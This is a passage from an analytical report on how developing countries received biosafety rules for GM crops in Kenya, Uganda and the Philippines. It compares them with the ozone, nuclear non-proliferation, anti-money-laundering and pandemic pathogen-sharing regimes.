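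The two cabinet decisions had opposite effects, but each gave its opponents a procedural complaint that had nothing to do with whether GM maize is safe. Ministers ignored the regulator in 2012 and neglected the public in 2022.

### Uganda's twice-rejected bills

Uganda's conflict was between its elected institutions. The president's own government introduced the first bill. Parliament of Uganda's *Bill Progress* lists the finance minister, Maria Kiwanuka, as the sponsor and dates the first reading to February 2013. Parliament did not pass the bill until October 2017.

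President Yoweri Museveni declined to sign the GMO bill. He wanted protection for the communities that had bred Uganda's traditional crops and livestock, and worried that GM seed might mix with indigenous seed and later prove faulty. Seed World's *Uganda Parliament Passes GMO Bill* reports that he wanted 12 changes, including the creation of gene banks and seed banks to preserve local varieties. The parliamentary committee agreed with him that GM material needed to be contained.

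In November 2018 Parliament passed a revised version, the Genetic Engineering Regulatory Bill, which added strict liability for harm. Campaign groups welcomed this, while many scientists feared that no developer would take the risk. Musoke writes in *Museveni’s GMO law dilemma* that the vote brought "celebration and frustration in equal measure", and that six months later the president had neither signed the bill nor written to explain why.

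Uganda's constitution gives a president 30 days to respond to a bill and counts no response as assent. ISAAA's *Uganda's Biosafety Bill May Soon Be Enacted into a Law* reported that the Speaker was expected to use this rule to let the bill become law without a signature, but this did not happen. Genetic Literacy Project's *Uganda’s president rejects GMO safety bill for second time* (2019) reported that Museveni sent the bill back again in August 2019, asking members to reconsider the use of dangerous viruses and bacteria, the handling of GM seed, and the sharing of benefits between breeders and indigenous communities. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, also lists liability and administrative arrangements among the issues he raised.

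Parliament could have overridden the president by passing the bill a third time with the votes of two-thirds of all its members, but it did not. As of 2026, Uganda still has no biosafety law, and the national science council regulates field trials under an older statute.

The president rejected a fairly light bill and then a strict one that met several of his demands, so a desire for stricter rules does not explain his decisions well. He may have had objections that no drafting could satisfy, or he may have found it convenient to leave the matter open. Outsiders cannot easily tell which.

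The stalemate has left both sides worse off than either bill would have. ISAAA's *High Hopes as Uganda's Biotech Bill Gets 'Second Chance'* reports that farmers at a 2018 conference described heavy crop losses and pleaded for the law. Ugandan scientists later asked Parliament to bring the bill back, according to Food Business MEA's *New hope for Ugandan biotech sector*. Campaigners who wanted strict liability do not have it either.

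### The Philippine ruling on Golden Rice and eggplant

Filipino farmers have grown GM corn since the early 2000s, but two food crops from public institutions met far more resistance. One is the borer-resistant eggplant that Bangladesh adopted, which the University of the Philippines Los Baños adapted to local varieties. The other is Golden Rice, a vitamin A crop. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) led its development in the country.

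In April 2012 Greenpeace, the farmer-scientist network MASIPAG and others asked the Supreme Court to stop the eggplant's field trials through a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Court of Appeals halted the trials in 2013. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in December 2015 and also struck down the agriculture department's GM rules. In July 2016 it set its decision aside because the trials were over and the government had already written new rules. The new rules brought more ministries into the review and required an elected local official on the committee overseeing each field trial.

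PhilRice applied to test Golden Rice in February 2017. MASIPAG and Greenpeace objected that April and asked for a hearing. The government's National Anti-Poverty Commission passed on complaints about weak consultation and a lack of independent assessment. Regulators approved the field trial in May 2019, food use that December and commercial planting in July 2021. Opponents appealed to the agriculture secretary, who rejected their case in June 2022. They went back to the Supreme Court on 17 October 2022, and regulators approved commercial planting of the eggplant the next day.

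The Supreme Court sent the case to the Philippine Court of Appeals, which heard witnesses in late 2023. It ruled on 17 April 2024 in *MASIPAG v. Secretary of the Department of Agriculture*, revoking Golden Rice's planting permit and ordering the university to stop all commercial planting of the eggplant.

Their most persuasive criticism was about monitoring. The regulators admitted that they did not look for health problems once people were eating Golden Rice, because they considered it equivalent to ordinary rice. When new safety information arrived, they searched the scientific literature. The university could require its own seed producers to file reports, but could not say how it would trace seed that one farmer sold to another. The judges pointed to "Sige Sige" corn, which farmers had bred from GM seed and sold without approval. Farmers could file complaints through a website, but this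 was of little use in villages without internet access.

A second, narrower criticism concerned the membership of PhilRice's committee in Isabela province. The committee listed no elected official when it endorsed the 2017 application, and PhilRice added one only after regulators had issued the trial permit. One original member was an elected village councillor at the time, but the form listed her as president of a federation of rural clubs. The judges held that she did not count and that "substantial compliance" was not enough. They concluded that the trial permit was invalid and that the planting permit was therefore invalid too.

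The government replied that several expert panels had found both crops as safe as their ordinary versions. Town councils at both Golden Rice trial sites had held public hearings and supported the trials. PhilRice added that judges should not override the political choices of accountable bodies unless there was an "unmistakable democratic deficit". The court answered that Philippine judges have a constitutional duty to check whether officials acted lawfully.

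The ruling is stronger on procedure than on risk. The judges found a grave threat partly because scientists disagreed and the effects were uncertain. They ordered a halt until agencies submitted "proof of safety", but did not say how much proof would be enough. Even a regulator that fixes a defective committee can't remove every scientific disagreement. In explaining the halt, the judges also did not weigh the harm of delay to children who lack vitamin A, whom the rice was meant to help.

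Reactions to the ruling were split. MASIPAG called it a "triumph of farmers and the people", according to GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped*. By the end of April, 50 members of the national science academy had signed a statement against the ruling, according to NAST PHL's *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed*.

The original ruling had also frozen every new GM application, including imports. The government warned that this would hurt pig and poultry farmers, who depend on imported GM corn and soybean meal. In August 2024 the court lifted the general freeze because other applicants had not been given a chance to be heard, according to BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov’t motion*. The halt on both crops remained in place, and PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.

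The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and the ruling remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The court seems not to have decided the case by October 2026. Regulators have kept approving other crops, including a GM rice with extra iron and zinc, cleared for commercial planting in April 2026.

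Organizations that promote GM crops have also held events for judges. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event for members of the judiciary that ISAAA held with CropLife Philippines, an industry group. Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals took part, and the program included a visit to a seed plant. ISAAA had also held a workshop with the seed company Bayer in September 2025, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Judges need to understand the science, but ISAAA had itself been a party to the earlier eggplant lawsuit. Campaigners could reasonably object if only one side teaches the judges, and the workshops may make it harder for campaigners to accept a future ruling in favour of the crops.

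### Legitimate to whom?

No group in these conflicts spoke for a whole country, and farmers were on both sides in all three.

| Group | Kenya | Uganda | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Banned GM food in 2012, then lifted the ban in 2022 | Ministers proposed a law, Parliament passed it twice, and the president refused it twice | Ministries approved both crops, while some local governments banned GM planting |
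| Courts | Issued conflicting orders | Had little part | Stopped both crops |
| Farmers | The Peasants League sued, while others wanted insect-resistant maize | Some pleaded for the law, while other groups wanted stricter terms | MASIPAG sued, while others planted 741,000 hectares of GM corn |
| Scientists | Many criticized the ban | Asked Parliament to revive the bill | The national academy opposed the ruling |

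Scientists mostly cared whether a decision followed the evidence, while judges asked whether officials had followed the rules and campaigners asked who had taken part. A regulator could fully satisfy one group and still lose the others' support, as PhilRice did.

### Each side called the other foreign

Supporters of GM crops have long described strict rules as a European import. Paarlberg's book makes this argument in scholarly form, and African politicians had made it earlier. In *We'll Feed Our People As We See Fit*, a September 2000 *Washington Post* article, Nigeria's agriculture minister, Hassan Adamu, accused well-fed critics abroad of presuming to know what was best for hungry Africans.

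Opponents make the same accusation about the United States and its companies. In a statement on the Philippine case, Greenpeace accused the agriculture department of aiding "foreign corporations" that threatened Filipinos' farming independence. Kenyan critics linked the end of the import ban to trade talks with Washington. The United States had complained about the ban for years and opened a new round of talks in July 2022, less than three months before Ruto lifted it. The timing suggests a connection, but Ruto had supported lifting the ban since at least 2015, and the drought gave him a separate reason to do so.

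Both accusations contain some truth. European scientists began Golden Rice. An Indian company developed the eggplant's gene, and American aid supported the wider project. Greenpeace is an international organization, and the Kenyan Peasants League belongs to La Via Campesina, a global farmers' network. But PhilRice and the university are Filipino public institutions, and the court stopped them with a remedy that the Philippine Supreme Court had created in 2010. Museveni's worries about Ugandan seed did not obviously come from anyone else. Knowing who paid for an argument is a reason to check it, but does not show that it is wrong.

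### Should regulators judge social and economic effects?

Many countries wanted to weigh social and economic effects more broadly than the Protocol's Article 26 allows. The African Union's model law goes further, and the Philippines has experts assess social, economic, ethical and cultural effects.

Supporters see this as protection for small farmers. A safety review does not assess whether families will go into debt for seed, organic growers will lose buyers, or a crop suits only large farms. Burkina Faso's cotton supports their case, because an economic review might have revealed the short fibres before farmers planted the crop.

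Critics say Article 26 gives governments an opening to refuse crops arbitrarily. Scientists broadly agree on how to test a protein for toxicity, but economists have no comparable method for predicting how a seed will affect village life. A minister who wants to refuse a crop can always find some group that might lose from it. In 2009, the economist José Falck-Zepeda warned that unclear requirements under Article 26 could raise costs and delay useful crops. Some critics add that farmers can decide for themselves whether a seed is worth its price.

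That last argument is strong for cotton or maize seed, which a farmer buys each year and can stop buying. It is weaker when pollen reaches a neighbour's field or when one company buys the whole harvest, because the people affected did not all choose the crop.

The treaty's members have not resolved this. An expert group drafted voluntary guidance, but in 2018 the members only took note of it. A workable rule would probably have to count the losses from refusing a crop as well as those from approving it, set out the method in advance and require published reasons. Even then, an assessment may not settle a dispute. Philippine regulators had social and economic experts review both crops, but opponents still complained that the research was inadequate.

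### Regulators who defend the rules

Some African officials reject the idea that the rules are foreign or have failed. In December 2022, regulators from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Sudan defended their systems at an event during the UN biodiversity conference in Montreal. Ghana ratified the Protocol in 2003, passed its law in 2011 and approved its first GM crop, a cowpea, in 2022. Eric Okoree, who headed Ghana's biosafety authority, said the country "wasn't slow" but "very purposeful", according to MyJoyOnline.

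His claim is plausible but hard to test. Ghanaian scientists had to finish years of field trials before the authority had anything to approve, so it did not cause most of the wait. An official could also say afterward that any delay was deliberate.

Malawi's account is better evidence of ownership. Its registrar, Lilian Chimphepo, said the country had no law when GM maize arrived as food aid during a crisis, so it rushed to write one. Malawi passed the act in 2002, which by her account was seven years before it joined the Protocol.

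The event was also a friendly setting, since a group led by ISAAA organized it and all four countries had approved at least one GM crop. Officials from Zambia or Uganda might have described the same treaty differently. Some claims needed checking. Sudan's representative said GM cotton yielded more than four times as much as conventional cotton, far above the gains in careful studies elsewhere. Kenya's representative said farmers would have insect-resistant maize by March 2023, although a court had just frozen GM imports.

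### What raised acceptance and what lowered it

No survey has tracked acceptance across these countries over time, and the three conflicts are well known because they went badly. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from a few cases.

Crops that people do not eat directly seem to have gained acceptance more easily. Kenya approved GM cotton while it still banned GM food, India grew GM cotton but stopped GM eggplant, and Philippine GM corn goes largely to animal feed. Nigeria's GM cowpea is an exception to this tendency. Visible results probably also helped. By 2024 Filipino farmers had grown GM corn for two decades and the livestock industry depended on it, which gave the government a practical argument against the general freeze.

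Public ownership helped less than supporters might have expected. Golden Rice and GM eggplant both came from public institutions, yet they became the most contested GM crops in the Philippines.

Acceptance suffered most clearly when officials ignored their own procedure or treated objections as a formality. Kenya's cabinet did this twice. In the Philippines, opponents asked for a hearing in 2017, but their fullest one came in court in 2023. An earlier public hearing might not have changed their minds, but it would have left them with fewer grounds for a lawsuit.

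Weak monitoring probably also damaged the rules' legitimacy. The Philippine judges cited it as a main reason for stopping two crops that the expert reviewers had cleared. A regulator that can show what happens after planting can better answer people who doubt its decision to approve a crop.

Information and access may matter more to ordinary consumers than they do to campaigners. In a survey of 333 Filipino adults, the strongest predictors of willingness to eat Golden Rice were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it, according to ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026). The sample is small, and people often don't buy things they said they would.

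## Did other risk-centered regimes land the same way?

The biosafety rules met a mixed reception, perhaps partly for reasons specific to genetically modified food. Developing countries have also joined international regimes for ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear material, money laundering and dangerous viruses, so these regimes can help test that explanation. This section compares them on five questions: who caused the risk, who bears it, what joining costs, what money or technology comes with membership, and who decides.

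In biosafety, companies in a few exporting countries created the risk, and farmers and ecosystems in the importing countries bear most of it. Joining the regime requires a law and the staff to apply it, and the GEF contributed about $106 million over fifteen years. Each importing government decides for itself what to let in, which is more discretion than poor countries usually get.

### Why India and China held out on ozone

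The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift upward and destroy the ozone. Rich countries had done most of the damage. In 1987 they had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 percent of the CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). They also faced the greatest risk, since ozone loss is smallest over the tropics and pale skin burns most easily.

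Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to start cutting CFCs and gave developing countries ten more years, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year. During those ten years, developing countries could raise their use up to that limit. In the 1987 text, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes, members made a vague commitment to "facilitate access" to substitutes but created no fund.

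India and China initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. Both argued that the countries that had caused ozone depletion should pay to fix it. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four. Substitutes cost more, and foreign companies controlled the technology. India also feared depending on chemicals it could not make, some of which would later need replacing. About two-thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses, and officials did not know how to find them, let alone make them switch. Some Indian critics called the treaty green imperialism.

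India and China could have wrecked the treaty by staying out. When 28 countries had signed, the U.S. State Department observed in a cable that the two used relatively little of these chemicals but might use a great deal later. Even if they joined, the treaty's per-person limit was generous. With about 1.1 billion people, China could legally have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s.

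In June 1990 the members met in London and revised the agreement, creating the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance according to the UN's scale of dues. The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the net extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory spends $3 million on new equipment and then saves $1 million in running costs, its incremental cost is $2 million.

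Members also linked developing countries' duties to the aid they receive. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the amended *Article 5* states that these countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology arriving. A government that cannot comply because the help fell short can notify the other members, who cannot open non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and considered the case. The Cartagena Protocol, which leaves direct aid optional, has no such provision.

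The voting rules gave poorer countries an equal say. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's governing committee, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* page, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group.

India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told parliament that August that the London meeting had "largely accepted" India's position and that India was still deciding whether to join, according to the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, and each accepted the London changes the day it joined (Ozone Secretariat, *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements*, 2009).

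Money was only part of the reason. The treaty also barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, and provided for a later ban on some products containing them. Pfluger concludes that aid and technology, together with this threat to trade, outweighed India's objections. China had more positive reasons, as its exporters wanted to keep selling refrigerators abroad and its environment agency expected to gain authority and staff by running the fund's projects.

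India and China refused one version of the treaty and accepted another, which is good evidence that the terms mattered. But more than twenty developing countries joined before the London meeting, when there was still no fund. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988. Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda followed that year, and Brazil joined in March 1990. Most governments evidently did not need the money to sign, though some may have expected it. India and China did need it, and they were the countries whose absence would have weakened the treaty.

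### What the ozone fund has paid

By 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved about $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It has backed 10,584 projects in 144 countries, including factory conversions, training for repair technicians and customs officers, and a small ozone office in each government. The money went mainly to countries that use more of the chemicals, which received about $3.7 billion, while countries that use few received about $350 million.

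The scale of funding explains much of the difference from biosafety. The fund's budgets for 2000 to 2014 totaled about $2.5 billion, more than twenty times what the GEF gave biosafety in roughly the same years. The fund also renews its grants for the ozone offices, so officials can stay in their jobs, whereas many biosafety offices emptied when their project ended.

Indian critics still found the bargain disappointing. In the late 1990s, the non-profit Development Alternatives wrote in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* that technology transfer was largely a "non-starter", because the fund's procedures could not handle buying know-how from companies that wanted to keep their trade secrets. It also described small aerosol fillers who wanted to change propellants but could not get help paying to meet safety standards. *Widening the gap*, an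 article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, complained that both the old chemicals and their substitutes had become expensive.

India's fear of having to switch more than once came true. Many factories replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, but developing countries must stop using almost all HCFCs by 2030. The next replacements, HFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them too. Developing countries again got more time. Most had to freeze their HFC use in 2024, while a smaller group that includes India, Pakistan and the Gulf states has until 2028.

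Ratification became universal on 16 September 2009, when Timor-Leste joined as the 196th party. The parties have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Governments have recently found it harder to agree on funding. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat told delegates in July 2026. In November, governments settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the Secretariat called the package adequate, but many delegates said it did not match real needs. If the panel is right, some developing countries may soon have grounds to use the clause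 that excuses them when help falls short.

Ozone was also an easier problem than most. A few dozen companies made the chemicals, substitutes were nearly ready, and the largest American producer came to support controls. Pfluger argues, for reasons like these, that other treaties are unlikely to repeat the ozone treaty's success. The argument is persuasive as a warning against expecting a copy of the fund to achieve the same result.

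### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to civilian nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

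The nuclear-weapon states created most of the risk, but the whole world bears it, and the countries without weapons take on most of the obligations. Nearly all developing countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway. A country with no plans for a bomb gave up little and gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

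Access to the promised technology soon narrowed. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments began meeting the next year, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members decide by consensus which equipment and material to export only under conditions. Since 1992 they have generally required a buyer to put all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection, and in 2011 they tightened the conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce fuel for a reactor or a bomb.

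Many developing countries complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which they did not belong, was restricting trade that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them. The suppliers could fairly answer that India's 1974 nuclear test had shown the danger of that trade. They weakened that answer in 2008, when they exempted India from their own rule after heavy American lobbying. India had never joined the treaty, yet it obtained better terms than countries that had complied with it for decades. The group includes some developing countries, which help write its rules. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined in the mid-1990s, and Mexico followed in 2012.

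The other benefit is the IAEA's technical cooperation program, most of which has little to do with power stations. It supplies radiotherapy equipment, trains doctors, and helps countries breed crops and control pests. In the 1990s it helped eliminate the tsetse fly from Zanzibar's main island by releasing males sterilized with radiation. In the early 2020s the agency sought roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions for the program, an average of about €600,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries and territories it serves.

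Technical help of this kind is useful but a weak reward for giving up weapons, because any IAEA member can receive it. Pakistan has, although it never joined the treaty. Some of the help may even encourage weapons programs. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Governments that already wanted a bomb may have been more likely to ask for that help, so the finding does not show that the aid caused the weapons programs. The ozone fund does not raise this concern, because an ozone-friendly refrigerator cannot be turned into a weapon.

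Power over the nuclear regime is uneven. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, while the full membership elects the other 22 for two years. Some of the 13 have usually been developing countries, including India and South Africa. But the agency can only report a violation. The UN Security Council decides how to respond, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a veto there.

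Iran's case shows how little protection compliance can give. Iran had broken its obligations by running a secret nuclear program, which came to light in 2002. In 2015 it accepted strict limits and inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance. Iran then began to reduce its compliance.

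### Why Brazil declined stricter inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program close to sites they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country declares much more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. About 140 countries now apply it, but Brazil does not.

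Brazil's record made this refusal awkward. Its military ran a secret enrichment program in the 1970s and 1980s. A civilian government ended it, and in 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency through which they inspect each other's nuclear sites. Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1998, after calling it discriminatory for thirty years.

In its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to its treaty obligations until the weapon states had made progress on disarmament. It also had practical reasons for refusing. It wanted to protect the design of its enrichment centrifuges, and in 2004 it kept them partly behind screens until it and the IAEA agreed on how to inspect them. Its navy is building a nuclear-powered submarine and wants to keep that work private. Officials also say the joint agency with Argentina already provides enough assurance.

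The argument from the joint agency is serious, since few countries let a neighbour's inspectors in at all. But regular inspections concentrate on declared sites, while the Additional Protocol exists to find undeclared ones, and Brazil itself once had a secret program. The disarmament argument is harder to judge. Brazil's diplomats have made it consistently since the 1960s, which suggests conviction, but it also protects the centrifuges and the submarine. In either case, the unkept promise in Article VI gave Brazil a respectable reason to say no. The suppliers eventually accommodated Brazil's position in their 2011 conditions, which accept a regional inspection arrangement in place of the Additional Protocol for the time being.

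### How the grey list works

The Group of Seven rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it added terrorist financing to its work after September 2001. Under its forty recommendations, governments should make certain acts crimes, and banks should identify customers and report suspicious payments. Its 40 members include about ten developing and emerging economies, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Nearly all other governments have promised through regional bodies to follow the recommendations but do not vote on them.

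Criminals everywhere launder money, and much of it passes through rich countries' banks, companies and property. Developing countries have their own reason to stop this, because corrupt officials often hide stolen public money abroad.

Grey-listing follows several steps:

1. Foreign assessors visit the country and grade its laws and how well they work in practice.
2. A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve.
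3. If it does too little, the FATF negotiates an action plan with the government and publishes the country's name on a list of places under increased monitoring.
4. Members review its progress up to three times a year.
5. After the government finishes the plan, assessors visit again, and the FATF removes the name if they are satisfied.

The FATF does not ask banks to take special measures against grey-listed countries, though its separate blacklist carries much heavier penalties. Many banks still check grey-listed countries more closely or avoid them, since a fine costs more than a small customer is worth. The punishment therefore comes mostly from private companies, and the FATF does not need a treaty or a court to impose it.

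*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that grey-listing by the FATF reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of its annual output, based on data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. That would be a very large loss, and the true effect is probably smaller, because countries are often listed when they are already in political or financial trouble and investors are leaving anyway. The study adjusts for many such conditions but can't account for all of them. A 2017 study of the FATF's earlier blacklist, by Svetlana Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, found no consistent effect on cross-border bank flows.

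Countries change their laws for fear of the list, whether or not the loss is that large. Uganda, which has failed for more than a decade to enact a biosafety law, was on the grey list from 2020 to 2024. In 2022 alone, its parliament amended the laws on money laundering, companies, partnerships and trusts to get off it. The pressure sometimes led to enforcement as well as new laws. Pakistan convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing in 2020 while it was trying to leave the list.

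J. C. Sharman's *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) examines why poor states adopt anti-money-laundering rules. Sharman found that they did so because the FATF had named and shamed other states, because they feared looking suspect to foreign investors, and because respectable states were expected to have such laws. He found little sign that they had weighed the costs and benefits and decided that the rules would reduce crime at home. A standard package therefore spread to very different countries, including some with hardly any financial sector to abuse.

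Sharman later tested whether the rules bind rich countries equally. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), he, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson emailed about 3,700 firms in more than 180 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to set up an untraceable company. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in small tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the laxest. The FATF's first list of uncooperative places, in June 2000, had named 15 countries and territories, none a FATF member. The email experiment casts doubt on whether that list identified where the risk was.

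### Who pays for the caution

Banks can meet anti-money-laundering rules most cheaply by dropping customers who cost too much to check. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. A court order delayed the closure of Dahabshiil's account. Somalia had almost no working banks, so many families could receive money from abroad only through transfer companies.

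International payments also depend on correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and pass payments along. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Low profits and new banking rules explain part of the decline, but the banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls and poor governance.

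Poor customers within countries also lost out. South Africa's rules required proof of a home address, which people in informal settlements often lacked. Regulators exempted small accounts from this requirement in 2004, and banks then launched a basic account for low-income customers. The FATF accepts simpler checks where the risk is low, and in 2025 it changed its standards to encourage them. Many poorer countries had been stricter than the standards required, partly because their regulators feared a bad rating.

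Governments also misused the laws. Just before Uganda's January 2021 election, the authorities froze the bank accounts of two civil society networks, citing terrorist financing, and released the money weeks afterward.

Developing countries get no dedicated fund for this work, though the IMF, the World Bank and individual donors pay for training. In October 2024 the FATF said it would prioritize larger and richer financial sectors when choosing which countries to review for listing. The least developed countries now face review only if the FATF judges their risk significant, and they then get up to two years to improve. The FATF expected the change to cut the number of low-capacity countries on the list by about half, in effect admitting that the old method had focused too much on the weakest countries.

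### Indonesia withholds its flu samples

For half a century, governments had sent flu samples for free to laboratories that work with the World Health Organization (WHO). Those laboratories track how the virus changes and pass suitable strains to vaccine companies. The system worked well for countries that could afford the vaccines.

By 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking, and that Indonesia would have had to buy it at a commercial price. She stopped sending virus samples. She relied on the principle in the Convention on Biological Diversity that countries have sovereign rights over their biological resources, a principle that later supported the Nagoya Protocol.

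The refusal was dangerous because a virus that began to spread easily between people might have gone unnoticed for weeks, and Indonesians would have been among the first to die. Critics called the idea of "viral sovereignty" reckless. But Indonesia's earlier requests for fairer terms had achieved little, and WHO members agreed to negotiate within months of the refusal.

In May 2011, WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under this voluntary framework, governments commit to share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and companies that receive them sign a binding contract with WHO. A vaccine maker can, for example, agree to donate at least a tenth of its output in a pandemic and reserve another tenth at affordable prices. Companies also pay a total of about $28 million a year to support laboratories and planning in poorer countries.

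The 2009 flu pandemic had shown why the contracts mattered. Rich countries had already booked most of the vaccine supply, and WHO's donations of 78 million doses to 77 poorer countries mostly arrived after the worst had passed. No flu pandemic has tested the 2011 contracts since. They cover only pandemic flu, so they did not help poorer countries get Covid-19 vaccines, which again arrived late. Sharing can also hurt the country that does it. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned travel from southern Africa within days.

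### The unfinished annex

According to WHO, its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding instrument. It extends the idea behind the flu framework to other pathogens. Companies that take part would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make in a pandemic, with at least half of that share free.

WHO members adopted the main text of the Pandemic Agreement but left the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing to an annex. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. They first planned to finish the annex by May 2026. After two weeks of talks in Geneva that ended on 13 November, they again committed to finishing it, this time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize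 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates in the September round had not agreed which germs count as having pandemic potential, what a country must do once it detects one, which laboratories and gene databases should take part, or to whom an advisory group should report. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours strong benefit-sharing duties, but he described the mood as calm and the positions as moving closer.

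Gene databases may be the hardest of these issues. In 2007 a company needed a physical sample, so Indonesia could bargain by withholding samples. Today a laboratory can begin designing a vaccine from a genetic sequence posted online. If anyone can download the sequence without signing a contract, a poorer country has much less to bargain with. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, also left WHO in January 2026, so the agreement will not bind its government.

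### Payment followed leverage

| Regime | Who caused the risk | Who bears it | Cost of joining | Money or technology | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | Seed companies in a few exporting countries | Farmers and ecosystems in importing countries | A law, a regulator and trained staff | About $106 million over 15 years | Each importing government |
| Ozone | Mostly rich countries | Everyone, least in the tropics | Replacing equipment and chemicals | $4.5 billion approved since 1991 | A majority of rich and of developing countries |
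| Nuclear | Five weapon states, then a few others | Everyone | No bomb, and inspections | Roughly €90 million a year for civilian uses | IAEA Board, Security Council and suppliers |
| Money laundering | Criminals, often through rich countries' banks | Victims of crime and corruption | New laws, bank checks and lost customers | Training, but no dedicated fund | 40 members, mostly rich |
| Pathogens | Nobody in particular | Everyone, most where vaccines come late | Sharing samples quickly | $28 million a year and some flu vaccine, with wider terms unsettled | WHO members together |

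Most developing countries joined each regime or promised to comply with it, but what they got in return varied. Rich countries paid substantial sums over ozone, and drug companies accepted obligations over flu, after poorer countries had withheld something others needed. India and China could have cancelled out the CFC cuts, and Indonesia had samples of the flu virus. African negotiators on biosafety had a strong moral case but little to withhold, because an exporter loses almost nothing when a small market refuses its seed. They won the right to refuse imports but got little help in using it.

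Money laundering fits this pattern less well. Rich countries needed poorer ones to cooperate, since a single lax banking system can let dirty money into all the others. But they could get that cooperation without paying for it, because small economies depend on foreign banks. India and China, by contrast, were large enough to make CFCs for their own markets, so a trade ban alone might not have won their cooperation.

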